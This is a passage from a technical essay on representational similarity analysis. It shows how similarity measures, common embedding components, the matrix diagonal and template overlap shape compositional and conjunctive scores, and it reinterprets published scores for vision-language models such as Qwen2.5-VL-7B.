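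The choice of similarity measure doesn't always affect the results. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used ten images for each combination of three uncorrelated features and found similar results with Euclidean distance and its default measure. But the measures can give very different results when all the embeddings share a large component.

### Subtracting the mean embedding

To see the effect of a common component, add a fifth unit with the value 3 to every embedding in the two-by-two example. Red L becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 3) under the compositional code and (1, 0, 0, 0, 3) under the conjunctive code. The fifth unit carries no information about the objects. The mean embedding is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3) under the compositional code, and subtracting it turns red L into (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0). The measures then compare as follows:

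| Measure | Compositional code, one shared feature value | Compositional code, none shared | Conjunctive code, any two conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Cosine | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cosine after subtracting the mean embedding | 0 | −1 | −0.33 |

Without the fifth unit, the cosines were 1/2 and 0 under the compositional code and 0 under the conjunctive code. The common component raises all of them, so a cosine of 0.9 is no evidence that two objects share a feature. Centring subtracts the average vector across stimuli, whereas Pearson correlation subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries. Pearson correlation would therefore remove a common component that was equally large in every unit, but not one concentrated in a few.

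The compositional cosines of 1, 0.91 and 0.82 are still evenly spaced, so they still correlate perfectly with a template of 1, 1/2 and 0. In this noiseless example, a constant common component therefore does not lower the score of a single layer. It matters when the analyst averages matrices over layers, as Haputhanthri and colleagues did, because layers with a large common component then have little influence on the pattern in the average. The similarities span only 0.18 in a layer with the fifth unit and 1 in a layer without it, so the layer without it has more than five times the influence.

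Centring produces negative values, but a cosine of −1 here means only that blue T is as far from the average as red L, in the opposite direction. The values also depend on the size of the set. With four colours and four shapes, they would be 1, 1/3 and −1/3. If some conjunctions are missing, the mean shifts towards the feature values that appear most often, which is another reason to include every conjunction.

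Common components of this kind are widespread. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that the cosines between input embeddings were mostly positive in almost all of the language models it examined. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measured how centring affected the averages of groups of similar embeddings. Centring reduced the mean cosine between these averages from 0.362 to 0.002 in the small language model Pythia-160m, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the vision model DINOv2.

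### Dimensions that dominate

A few dimensions often produce most of the common component. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four language models and found that one to five dimensions dominated cosine similarity in the later layers. In the final layer of one model, XLNet, a single dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. When they removed such a dimension from the final layer and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained less than 3% of the variation in the old ones.

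That last result shows why centring isn't always enough. Centring removes the effect of a dimension with a large but constant value, which only raises every cosine. But if the dimension also varies a lot, it determines which pairs look similar even after centring. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They estimated these from a large sample of text. Estimating them from only 16 conjunctions could inflate dimensions that hardly respond to the objects, so the mean and standard deviation should come from a larger set of images.

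Recent vision-language models have dominant dimensions too. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues examined 25 of them in *Mind the Spike* (September 2026). In 21 models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 83% to 100% of image tokens (the embeddings of image patches inside the language model) had a value at least 20 times the token's root-mean-square value on one of a few fixed dimensions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's embeddings have 3,584 dimensions, so that one dimension accounts for at least 400/3,584, or 11%, of such a token's squared length. If two tokens both have such a value on the same dimension with the same sign, that dimension adds at least 0.11 to their cosine, whatever the patches show. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, fewer than 2% of tokens met the criterion, which is a reason not to compare raw cosines between the two models.

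Ten of the 25 models also produced "spikes", in which a token's value on one of these dimensions is more than a thousand times the typical size. Ngnawé and colleagues found that slight changes to an image could create, remove or move them. Averaging over images offers little protection. They observed a spike of 19,628 times the typical size in one image, and averaging it with 80 ordinary embeddings would still leave a value 242 times the typical size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B did not spike in their tests, and they did not test Gemma-3-12B. An analyst who uses another model should check the largest values in its embeddings before computing any similarities.

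Another option is to compare only the rank order of the entries within each vector, so that a very large value affects the result only through its rank. Papadimitriou and Prince chose a rank-based measure for this reason and found nearly identical results with cosine and Euclidean distance. But they studied the input embeddings, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few dimensions dominated mainly in later layers. The measures may therefore agree less deeper in a network.

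Even after these corrections, similarity does not measure how much the network relies on a feature. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and found that the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a related problem with whole features. Two networks that both computed a complicated function of their inputs looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features. If colour changes the embedding more than shape does, it will also affect the similarity matrix more, even if the network relies on both equally.

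### Keeping two sets of images

Each conjunction's average embedding also retains some accidental variation from the images used to compute it. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain that such noise makes distances too large on average, because in a space with many dimensions random errors are mostly at right angles to the true difference. Suppose the squared distance between a single embedding and its conjunction's true average is 20. Averaging 81 independent images reduces this to about 0.25, and since each distance involves two averages, true squared distances of 2 and 4 come out as roughly 2.5 and 4.5. If some conjunctions vary more than others, the error differs between pairs and can change which pairs appear closest.

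The analyst should keep two independent sets of images for every conjunction and average each set separately, because later estimates of the conjunctive part of the code and of the reliability of the scores need both. One could divide a nine-by-nine grid of positions like a chessboard, with 41 positions in one set and 40 in the other. Neighbouring positions may have similar incidental effects on the embeddings, so it is better to draw new sizes, typefaces and backgrounds for each set as well.

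## Building the templates and calculating their baseline scores

The analyst can compute the observed similarity matrix from one embedding per conjunction and a similarity measure. To score the matrix, the analyst needs the two templates and the score each code would get on the other code's template, because that score is not zero.

### Filling in the templates

Haputhanthri and colleagues use four colours and four shapes, which give 16 conjunctions and a similarity matrix with 256 entries. Sixteen of these entries compare a conjunction with itself. The rest cover the 120 pairs of different conjunctions, each of which appears once above the diagonal and once below it.

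| Feature values in common | Entries | Compositional template | Conjunctive template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (the diagonal) | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 96 | 1/2 | 0 |
| None | 144 | 0 | 0 |

The compositional template is the average of the colour and shape matrices, as in the study by Assouel and colleagues. The conjunctive template is the entry-by-entry product of the same two matrices, so an entry is 1 only if both colour and shape match.

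The intermediate value of 1/2 treats the two features as equally important, but a template can also weight them differently. Papadimitriou and Prince, who used distances rather than similarities, gave two words a distance of 0 if they shared both a part of speech and a dictionary tag, 0.25 if they shared only the part of speech, and 0.5 if they shared only the tag. The analyst should fix such weights before looking at the embeddings, because otherwise the template partly describes the data it is supposed to test.

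### How much the two templates overlap

The templates agree on 160 of the 256 entries, so they correlate with each other. To calculate by how much, suppose each feature has $k$ values and pick an entry of the full matrix at random. Let $A$ be 1 if the two colours match and 0 otherwise, and let $B$ be the same for shape. In a crossed design $A$ and $B$ are independent, and each equals 1 with probability $1/k$. The compositional entry is $(A+B)/2$ and the conjunctive entry is $AB$, so

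$$\text{Var}\left(\tfrac{A+B}{2}\right) = \frac{k-1}{2k^2}, \qquad \text{Var}(AB) = \frac{k^2-1}{k^4}, \qquad \text{Cov} = \frac{1}{k^2} - \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k^2} = \frac{k-1}{k^3}$$

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k+1}}$$

| Values per feature | Conjunctions | Correlation between the templates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.816 |
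| 4 | 16 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.426 |

If a network's code is purely compositional and its similarities match the compositional template exactly, its conjunctive score is the correlation between the two templates. With four colours and four shapes, such a network has a compositional score of 1 and a conjunctive score of 0.632, even though no part of its code is specific to any conjunction. A purely conjunctive code likewise has a compositional score of 0.632.

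For $p$ features with $k$ values each, the same argument gives a correlation of $\sqrt{p(k-1)/(k^p-1)}$ between the templates. The numerator counts the independent ways embeddings can differ if they are sums of parts, and the denominator counts the independent ways they can differ under any code. In the four-by-four design these are 6 and 15, and their difference is the nine independent checks for a sum of parts mentioned earlier. Adding features separates the templates faster than adding values. With 64 conjunctions, the correlation is 0.471 for two features of eight values and 0.378 for three features of four values.

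Reporting the correlation between templates is good practice. Grootswagers and colleagues used four templates, one per visual feature, and found correlations between −0.007 and −0.008, so a high score on one gives almost no information about the score on another. The compositional and conjunctive templates are correlated, so their scores are related.

### The published score and its baseline

Haputhanthri and colleagues reported a conjunctive score of 0.6278 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, within 0.005 of the 0.632 that a purely compositional code would get. They don't give this baseline, but it follows from the algebra above if their templates have the values in the first table and they used the Pearson correlation over all 256 entries. On those assumptions, Qwen's conjunctive score is no evidence that any part of its code is conjunctive.

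The near match isn't evidence that the conjunctive part is zero either, because it could be a coincidence. Qwen's compositional score is 0.93, below 1, so its similarities differ from the compositional template, and such differences can raise or lower the conjunctive score.

The baseline also affects how to interpret the difference between the two scores. A perfect compositional code would have a difference of 0.368 in this design, so Qwen's 0.299 is large. In a two-by-two design, the same code would have a difference of only 0.184, so differences from studies with different numbers of feature values are not comparable.

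### Why the diagonal matters

These calculations depend on including the diagonal. Without it, the conjunctive template is constant, so its standard deviation is 0 and the conjunctive score becomes 0/0. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* describes the same problem in brain data, where correlation tests can't detect a geometry in which all stimuli are equally far apart, because the predicted distances don't vary.

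Researchers normally leave out the diagonal because it usually contains no data. A vector's cosine with itself is 1 whatever the network does, and in a matrix of distances the diagonal is 0 by definition, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* notes. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard analysis as a comparison of the entries above the diagonal, and Papadimitriou and Prince used those below it.

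An analyst who wants a conjunctive score has to break with this practice and include the diagonal. They can use either the full matrix or the diagonal plus one triangle, which avoids counting every pair twice. The second option leaves 136 entries, of which 16 are on the diagonal, 48 are for pairs that share one value and 72 are for pairs that share none. It raises the correlation between the templates from 0.632 to 0.746, because the diagonal makes up 12% of the entries instead of 6%. If Haputhanthri and colleagues used the second option, Qwen's 0.6278 is well below the baseline instead of almost equal to it.

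### A formula for the conjunctive score

The conjunctive template has only two values, so the conjunctive score has a simple formula. Let $n$ be the number of conjunctions, and let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the observed off-diagonal similarities. The diagonal entries are all 1 and make up a fraction $1/n$ of the full matrix. Then

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)(1-m), \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{template}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

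$$\text{Var}_{\text{observed}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)(1-m)^2 + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)v$$

The first term of the last expression comes from the gap between the diagonal and everything else, the second from differences among the off-diagonal entries. The correlation simplifies to

$$\text{conjunctive score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{n\,v}{(1-m)^2}}}$$

For a pure compositional code in the four-by-four design, $m$ is 0.2 and $v$ is 0.06. This gives $1/\sqrt{1 + 1.5}$, or 0.632 again.

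The formula for the conjunctive score does not use colour or shape, so shuffling Qwen's 120 off-diagonal similarities among the pairs would not change the score. It measures how uniform these similarities are relative to their distance from 1, and any variation among them lowers it, whether that variation comes from shared features, chance or something else.

Suppose a network has a purely conjunctive code, but chance makes its off-diagonal similarities scatter around 0. With 16 conjunctions and a standard deviation of 0.1, its conjunctive score is 0.93. With a standard deviation of 0.2 the score is 0.78, and with 0.31 it is about 0.63, the same as for a noiseless compositional code. The effect is stronger in larger designs, because they have more off-diagonal entries for each diagonal one. With 100 conjunctions, a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the score to 0.71.

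This explains why LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.5634) and Gemma-3-12B (0.4615) have lower conjunctive scores than a purely compositional code, even though such a code already has no conjunctive part. Solving the formula for the spread shows that the standard deviation of the off-diagonal similarities is 37% of $1-m$ in LLaVA and 48% in Gemma, compared with 31% for a purely compositional code. The models' similarities vary more than those in the compositional template, but the conjunctive score doesn't show why.

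The published scores also show that Haputhanthri and colleagues can't have used a rank correlation with this conjunctive template. Their three conjunctive scores all differ, but a rank correlation would give every network the same score, because the 16 diagonal entries always have the highest ranks and the template doesn't distinguish among the others. For the full matrix, Spearman's rank correlation is always about 0.42, unless some of the 120 similarities are exactly equal. A rank correlation would otherwise be a reasonable choice, though Schütt and colleagues warn that the common versions favour templates with many tied values, and both templates here consist almost entirely of ties.

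### What the diagonal adds to the compositional score

Including the diagonal also affects the compositional score, and can mislead more seriously there. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) used a simulation to show that unrelated data sets can appear to correlate if the analyst leaves the diagonal in. For two matrices whose off-diagonal entries are unrelated, the expected correlation is the product of their conjunctive scores. For example, suppose two matrices each have 16 conditions and off-diagonal similarities scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have a conjunctive score of 0.93, so they correlate at about 0.86 although they have nothing in common except their diagonals.

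The compositional template has a conjunctive score of 0.632, so the diagonal alone contributes 0.632 times the network's conjunctive score to its compositional score. That is 0.40 of Qwen's 0.93 and 0.29 of Gemma's 0.62. The rest comes from the 120 pairs of different conjunctions. Let $g$ be the network's conjunctive score, $g_0$ the template's conjunctive score and $r_{\text{off}}$ the correlation over those pairs only. Then

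$$\text{compositional score} = g\,g_0 + \sqrt{1-g^2}\,\sqrt{1-g_0^2}\;r_{\text{off}}$$

The only unknown is $r_{\text{off}}$, the compositional score that each model would have had without the diagonal. Solving for it gives 0.88 for Qwen, 0.74 for LLaVA and 0.48 for Gemma. These scores hardly depend on how much of the matrix the researchers used. If they used one triangle plus the diagonal, Gemma's score becomes 0.47 and the other two stay the same to two decimals. As before, the scores do depend on the template values and on the Pearson correlation.

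These scores are better for comparing models than the published ones because no part of them is fixed by definition. The models rank in the same order, but the gaps between them are wider. Among pairs of different conjunctions, the compositional template accounts for 77% of the variation in Qwen and only 23% in Gemma, whereas the squares of the published scores are 86% and 38%. Gemma's similarities still vary with the shared features to some extent, since the expected $r_{\text{off}}$ would be 0 if its off-diagonal similarities were unrelated to them.

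A random template is a useful check on this. Papadimitriou and Prince sorted words into random groups that matched their verb classes in number and size, and used the resulting score as a baseline. They also advise comparing correlations across hypotheses or training stages instead of reading them as absolute strengths. A random template would show the problem with including the diagonal, because shuffling the compositional template's off-diagonal entries still leaves a matrix that correlates with the original at 0.40 on average when the diagonal is included.

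### Measuring the diagonal

The diagonal becomes informative if the analyst has two independent sets of images for each conjunction. The analyst then compares the average embedding of red L in the first set with that of red L in the second, and does the same for every other pairing of conjunctions across the two sets. This again gives a 16-by-16 matrix, but its diagonal now shows how similar two separate measurements of the same conjunction are. According to Ritchie (2022), brain researchers commonly use such matrices to test whether activity patterns distinguish the stimuli. The patterns do so on average if the diagonal values are higher than the others.

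A measured diagonal also corrects a distortion in the opposite direction from the scatter discussed above. Suppose a network has a pure compositional code with colour and shape vectors of length 1, and each averaged embedding keeps an accidental remainder, also of length 1, at right angles to everything else. Each embedding then has a squared length of 3 instead of 2.

| | Same conjunction | One shared value | None shared | Compositional score | Conjunctive score |
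|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of images | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Two sets compared | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.632 |

With one set, the remainder lowers the similarity between different conjunctions but not the similarity of a conjunction to itself, because a conjunction is compared with an identical copy of its own vector. This accidental remainder therefore looks like a conjunctive part and raises the conjunctive score from 0.632 to 0.80. With two sets, the remainder lowers both similarities in the same proportion, and the scores return to those of a pure compositional code. Noise in the embeddings can therefore raise the conjunctive score by shrinking the off-diagonal similarities or lower it by scattering them.

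Researchers disagree about whether to include the measured diagonal when comparing data with a template. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* recommends measuring it to check reliability, then leaving it out of the comparison. *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* suggests keeping it when testing models, because it gives the distances a meaningful zero point. The conjunctive template requires the diagonal, because it only distinguishes diagonal cells from off-diagonal ones. A sensible compromise is to include the measured diagonal in the conjunctive score and report the compositional score both with and without it.

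Diedrichsen and colleagues offer another solution. They estimate each distance from independent sets of data, so that the estimates average 0 when the true distance is 0. They compare the observed and predicted distances using a cosine instead of a correlation. A cosine doesn't subtract the mean, so it is defined even for a constant template, in which all conjunctions are equally far apart. But an ordinary cosine makes the two hypotheses hard to tell apart, because the squared distances of a purely compositional code in the four-by-four design have a cosine of 0.956 with the constant template.

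The difficulty arises partly because distances are not independent measurements. The distances from red L to red T and from red L to blue L both use the embedding of red L, so their errors are correlated. Diedrichsen and colleagues correct for this by transforming the distances until their errors are independent, a step called whitening. For the two templates here, the whitened cosine is exactly 0.632, the same as the correlation over the full matrix. The two values agree because, without noise, the whitened cosine equals a correlation between the centred matrices of dot products. The baseline of 0.632 therefore reflects a real resemblance between the two hypotheses and would remain even if the analyst left out the diagonal.

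In that tradition, the hypothesis that all conditions are equally distinct is the null model rather than a rival theory. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend comparing every other model with it, since whitened cosines are often close to 1 even for poor models, and *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* uses it this way for recordings related to finger movements. It is useful to treat the conjunctive template the same way. It describes a network that distinguishes the conjunctions but has no further structure, so a compositional analysis needs to measure how much better the compositional template does.

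### A design whose hypotheses disagree

The overlap between templates depends on the stimuli and the hypotheses, so a different design can sometimes remove it. For example, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on a text task. Each prompt contained two pairs of words and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". They used arbitrary tokens in place of real words and paired them afresh in each prompt.

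Li and Webb wanted to know whether the network solves the task with binding identifiers. On this hypothesis, it gives both words in the first pair one abstract tag and both words in the second pair another, regardless of which words they are. To answer, it looks up the queried word's tag and retrieves the attribute with the same tag. The rival hypothesis is that the network's attention heads represent the queried word itself.

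They wrote each of 20 problems in two versions with the same words and the same query. In one version the queried pair comes first and in the other it comes second. They then recorded the output of the relevant attention heads at the query and computed the cosine similarity between every two of the 40 prompts. Written as templates of ones and zeros, the hypotheses predict the following:

| Two prompts from | Pairs | Binding identifier | Word identity |
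|---|---|---|---|
| Different problems, queried pair in the same place | 380 | 1 | 0 |
| The same problem, queried pair in different places | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Different problems, queried pair in different places | 380 | 0 | 0 |

When the matrix is plotted with the prompts sorted by the position of the queried pair, the binding-identifier template appears as two solid blocks and the word-identity template as a diagonal line across the area between them. Both templates vary off the main diagonal, and no pair of different prompts has a 1 in both. The templates correlate at −0.16 over the 780 pairs, and at exactly 0 with the main diagonal included, so a high score on one can't come from a resemblance to the other.

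Li and Webb judged the result by the pattern in the matrix and did not report correlations with templates. They found a strong two-block structure in the heads that look up the identifier. The heads that retrieve the answer also had the blocks, plus a line connecting the two versions of each problem, so these heads seem to carry both kinds of information. The blocks don't show how abstract the identifier is, because in these prompts it always coincides with the position of the queried pair. A head that only recorded whether the matching word came first or second would produce the same blocks.

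The same method helps less with coloured letters. Treating the two sets of images as two versions of each conjunction gives 32 embeddings and 496 pairs. The conjunctive template then has a 1 for the 16 pairs that show the same conjunction in different images, so its correlation is defined without the diagonal. But the compositional template also has a 1 for those pairs, and the two templates still correlate at 0.51. Li and Webb's hypotheses differ on what makes two prompts similar, whereas the compositional and conjunctive hypotheses both predict that two images of a red L should be the most similar of all, and differ only on pairs such as red L and red T. Separating their contributions therefore requires fitting both templates at once.

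## Recognising different codes that earn similar scores

A published pair of scores is easier to interpret alongside the pairs that known codes would produce. An analyst can calculate these from each code's similarity matrix, without a network. The table below lists them for ten codes, using the four-by-four design, template values of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the Pearson correlation over all 256 entries. All the scores are calculated from these assumptions, and none comes from a trained network or a published study.

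| Code | Similarity: same colour | Same shape | Neither | Compositional score | Conjunctive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely compositional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.632 |
| Purely conjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.632 | 1 |
| Mixed, γ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.731 |
| Mixed, γ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.926 | 0.878 |
| Compositional, colour vectors twice as long as shape vectors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.542 |
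| Compositional, red resembles purple and L resembles E | 0.5 or 0.75 | 0.5 or 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.586 |
| Compositional, with random scatter of 0.13 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0 | about 0.925 | about 0.585 |
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.447 |
| Colour part and conjunctive part, no shape part | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.788 | 0.747 |
| Multiplicative, different values have similarity 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.971 | 0.799 |

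### Mixed codes

A network can add a part specific to the conjunction to its colour and shape parts. Let γ be the fraction of each embedding's squared length that comes from this conjunctive part. If all the parts are at right angles and the colour and shape parts are equally long, the similarity matrix is a weighted average of the two templates:

$$S = (1-\gamma)\,C + \gamma\,J$$

Here $C$ is the compositional template and $J$ the conjunctive one. Two objects that share one feature value have a similarity of $(1-\gamma)/2$. Over the full matrix, the templates have variances of 24/256 and 15/256 and a covariance of 12/256, so the scores are

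$$\text{compositional} = \frac{24-12\gamma}{\sqrt{24\,V}}, \qquad \text{conjunctive} = \frac{12+3\gamma}{\sqrt{15\,V}}$$

$$\text{with } V = 24(1-\gamma)^2 + 24\gamma(1-\gamma) + 15\gamma^2$$

Adding a small conjunctive part barely changes the compositional score. At γ = 0.2 the score is still 0.991, which few analysts would read as a departure from a purely compositional code. The conjunctive score is more sensitive, rising from 0.632 to 0.731.

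The compositional score stays higher than the conjunctive score until γ reaches about 0.56. A researcher who only checks which template fits better would therefore call a network compositional even if half of every embedding's squared length were specific to the conjunction.

Haputhanthri and colleagues reported a compositional score of 0.93 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A half-conjunctive code would have almost exactly the same compositional score, but its conjunctive score would be 0.88, while Qwen's is 0.63. No mixture of this kind can have a conjunctive score below the baseline of 0.632, so something else must have lowered Qwen's compositional score.

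### Other reasons for a lower compositional score

One candidate is a compositional code with unequal feature weights. If the colour vectors are twice as long as the shape vectors, a purely compositional code scores only 0.857 on the compositional template, because the template assigns equal similarity to same-colour and same-shape pairs. Qwen may well weight the features unequally. When Song, Lepori and Pavlick scored colour and shape separately in that model, the shape template fitted better under both of their questions.

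Resemblance between feature values can have a similar effect, but only if it is uneven. If every pair of colours and every pair of shapes had a similarity of 0.3, all the off-diagonal similarities would move the same fraction of the way to 1, and the scores would not change. But if red and purple have a similarity of 0.5, L and E do too, and all other pairs of values are unrelated, then a red L and a purple E have a similarity of 0.5 although they share no feature value, and the compositional score falls to 0.926. The four letters in the published study were L, T, H and E, so some unevenness is likely.

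A third possibility is random scatter among the off-diagonal similarities. Scatter with a standard deviation of 0.13 is enough to lower a purely compositional code's score to about 0.925.

The three rows for these codes have something in common. In each, the conjunctive score is 0.632 times the compositional score. To see why, let $A$ and $B$ again mark matching colours and matching shapes, and write the conjunctive template as

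$$AB = \left(A-\tfrac14\right)\left(B-\tfrac14\right) + \tfrac14(A+B) - \tfrac1{16}$$

If a code is a sum of parts and its embeddings are equally long, its similarities don't correlate with the first term. The second term is half the compositional template, and the last is a constant. The similarities' covariance with the conjunctive template is therefore half their covariance with the compositional template, whatever the weights or resemblances. Scatter leaves both covariances unchanged on average and lowers both scores by the same proportion.

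The ratio of the two scores is more informative than either score alone. In the published results, it is 0.68 for both Qwen and LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.74 for Gemma-3-12B, all above the 0.632 that a sum of parts would give. A small conjunctive part would explain this. For example, a mixed code with γ = 0.09 reproduces both of Qwen's scores if similarity is about 0.65 for pairs that share one feature and about 0.26 for pairs that share the other.

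But other codes fit the scores too. With only one set of images, accidental variation in the averaged embeddings also raises the ratio. And if Haputhanthri and colleagues used one triangle of the matrix plus the diagonal, the ratio for a purely compositional code would be 0.746, and none of the three models would exceed it. Because that detail is missing, the published scores aren't enough to tell whether there is a conjunctive part.

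### Codes with only one feature

Suppose a network represents colour and ignores shape. Pairs of objects with the same colour have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0, which gives a compositional score of 0.707 and a conjunctive score of 0.447. The difference of 0.26 is about the same as in LLaVA (0.265) and larger than in Gemma (0.159), even though this network couldn't tell a red L from a red T. A compositional score above the conjunctive score therefore does not show that a network represents both features.

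Scoring colour and shape separately exposes the problem. The colour template is $A$ and the shape template is $B$. Over the full matrix the two are uncorrelated, and their average is the compositional template, so

$$\text{compositional score} = \frac{r_{\text{colour}} + r_{\text{shape}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The network that ignores shape has a colour score of 1 and a shape score of 0. A purely compositional code has 0.707 on both, but if its colour vectors are twice as long as its shape vectors, it has 0.970 on colour and 0.243 on shape. The compositional score depends only on the sum of the colour and shape scores, so a value of 0.707 could come from 1 and 0 or from 0.5 and 0.5.

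The diagonal also distorts these scores, because every object has the same colour and shape as itself. A purely conjunctive code therefore scores 0.447 on both templates. The code in the table with a colour part, a conjunctive part and no shape part has a shape score of 0.19, which an analyst could easily mistake for a weak representation of shape. Without the diagonal, its colour score is 1 and its shape score is −0.25. The shape score is negative because no two different conjunctions share both colour and shape, so the two templates correlate at −0.25 when the diagonal is excluded. It is simpler still to report the average similarity separately for pairs with the same colour, pairs with the same shape and pairs that share neither.

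Haputhanthri and colleagues do not report separate scores, but their compositional scores allow a partial check. If pairs with the same shape are on average no more similar than pairs that share nothing, the compositional score cannot exceed $\sqrt{5/8}$, or about 0.79, however the network mixes colour and conjunctive parts. The same limit applies with colour and shape swapped. Qwen's score of 0.93 is well above this limit, so both colour and shape must contribute to its averaged matrix, though possibly in different layers.

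LLaVA's 0.83 is also above the limit, but the limit would be 0.85 if it were calculated for one triangle plus the diagonal. Gemma's 0.62 is below both limits, so it would be compatible with a matrix that reflects only one feature. The earlier study by Savietto and colleagues is better evidence that Gemma represents both features.

### Multiplicative codes

The codes so far add their parts, but a network could also multiply them. The tensor product of a colour vector and a shape vector, written $u_c \otimes v_s$, is a table of the products of each entry in one vector with each entry in the other. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Paul Smolensky proposed using the tensor product to bind a variable to its value, with each unit computing the product of a feature of the variable and a feature of the value.

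Similarities multiply as well:

$$(u_c \otimes v_s)\cdot(u_{c'} \otimes v_{s'}) = (u_c\cdot u_{c'})\,(v_s\cdot v_{s'})$$

If the vectors for different colours are at right angles to each other, and so are the vectors for different shapes, the product is 0 for every pair of different conjunctions. The code is then purely conjunctive, even though the network builds it from a colour vector and a shape vector by a fixed rule.

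The result changes when feature values resemble each other. Suppose any two different colours have a similarity of 0.5, and so do any two different shapes. A red L and a red T have a similarity of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and a red L and a blue T have a similarity of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The compositional score is 0.971 and the conjunctive score is 0.799, so an analyst would probably classify this network as compositional.

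Expanding the product shows where the compositional pattern comes from. Colour vectors with a similarity of 0.5 consist of a component that all colours share, $e_0$, and a component of their own. The same holds for the shapes, whose shared component is $g_0$. With all components of length 1 and at right angles,

$$u_{red} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(e_0 + e_{red}), \qquad v_L = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(g_0 + g_L)$$

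$$u_{red}\otimes v_L = \tfrac12\big(e_0\otimes g_0 \;+\; e_{red}\otimes g_0 \;+\; e_0\otimes g_L \;+\; e_{red}\otimes g_L\big)$$

The first term is the same for every object. The second depends only on colour and the third only on shape, so the network reuses them across conjunctions as an additive code would. Only the last term is specific to the red L, and all four terms have the same length.

Apart from the common term, the multiplicative code is a mixed code with γ = 1/3. Its similarities are 0.25 plus 0.75 times those of the mixed code. Neither the shift nor the scaling changes a correlation, so the two codes get the same pair of scores. So does the earlier compositional code with an accidental remainder in each averaged embedding. A second set of images would identify the accidental remainder, but it would not distinguish the multiplicative code from the mixed one.

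If different values have a similarity of ρ instead of 0.5, the equivalent mixture has

$$\gamma = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With ρ at 0.2, the compositional template scores 0.853 and the conjunctive template 0.944, so the code looks conjunctive. With ρ at 0.9, the scores are 0.999 and 0.658, and the code looks almost perfectly compositional. The compositional template scores higher whenever ρ is above about 0.28. The same rule for combining features can therefore receive either label, depending on how much the colours and shapes resemble each other.

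### Whether multiplication keeps the parts independent

Martin and Doumas (2019) argue in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* that human thought cannot use tensor products to combine concepts, because a variable and its value must stay independent. "Fuzzy" should make the same contribution whatever it applies to, so a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin should be more similar than a cactus and a penguin. With a tensor product, sharing "fuzzy" doesn't make them more similar, because their similarity is 1 for "fuzzy" multiplied by the similarity of cactus and penguin, which is close to 0.

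Martin and Doumas tested this with simulations and two behavioural experiments, in which people judged things that shared a role to be similar even when they judged the same things dissimilar in isolation. This result is expected if role and filler vectors are added. For example, if the vectors for "fuzzy", "cactus" and "penguin" are equally long and at right angles to each other, adding "fuzzy" to both "cactus" and "penguin" raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5.

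Lewis (2024), in *Grounded learning for compositional vector semantics*, works through the same argument for dogs and cats, assuming their similarity is 0.5. Multiplying both by "fluffy" leaves the similarity at 0.5, while adding "fluffy" raises it to 0.75. But Lewis doubts that a shared word should always make two phrases more similar. A bright light and a bright student are hardly more alike than a light and a student. The two senses of "bright" could be given separate vectors, but some differences in meaning are subtler, such as the difference between opening a book and opening a jar.

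Lewis gets the 0.75 from a representation that itself contains tensor products. It binds "fluffy" to the role of adjective and "cat" to the role of noun, then adds the two. The equivalent for coloured letters is

$$\text{red}\otimes\text{colour} + \text{L}\otimes\text{shape}$$

This is a sum of one vector per feature value, so it is a compositional code with the usual similarity of 1/2 for one shared value. The objection applies to multiplying red by L directly, not to every use of tensor products. Readers can infer little about a network's similarity matrix from a report that it "uses tensor products" unless they also know what the network binds to what.

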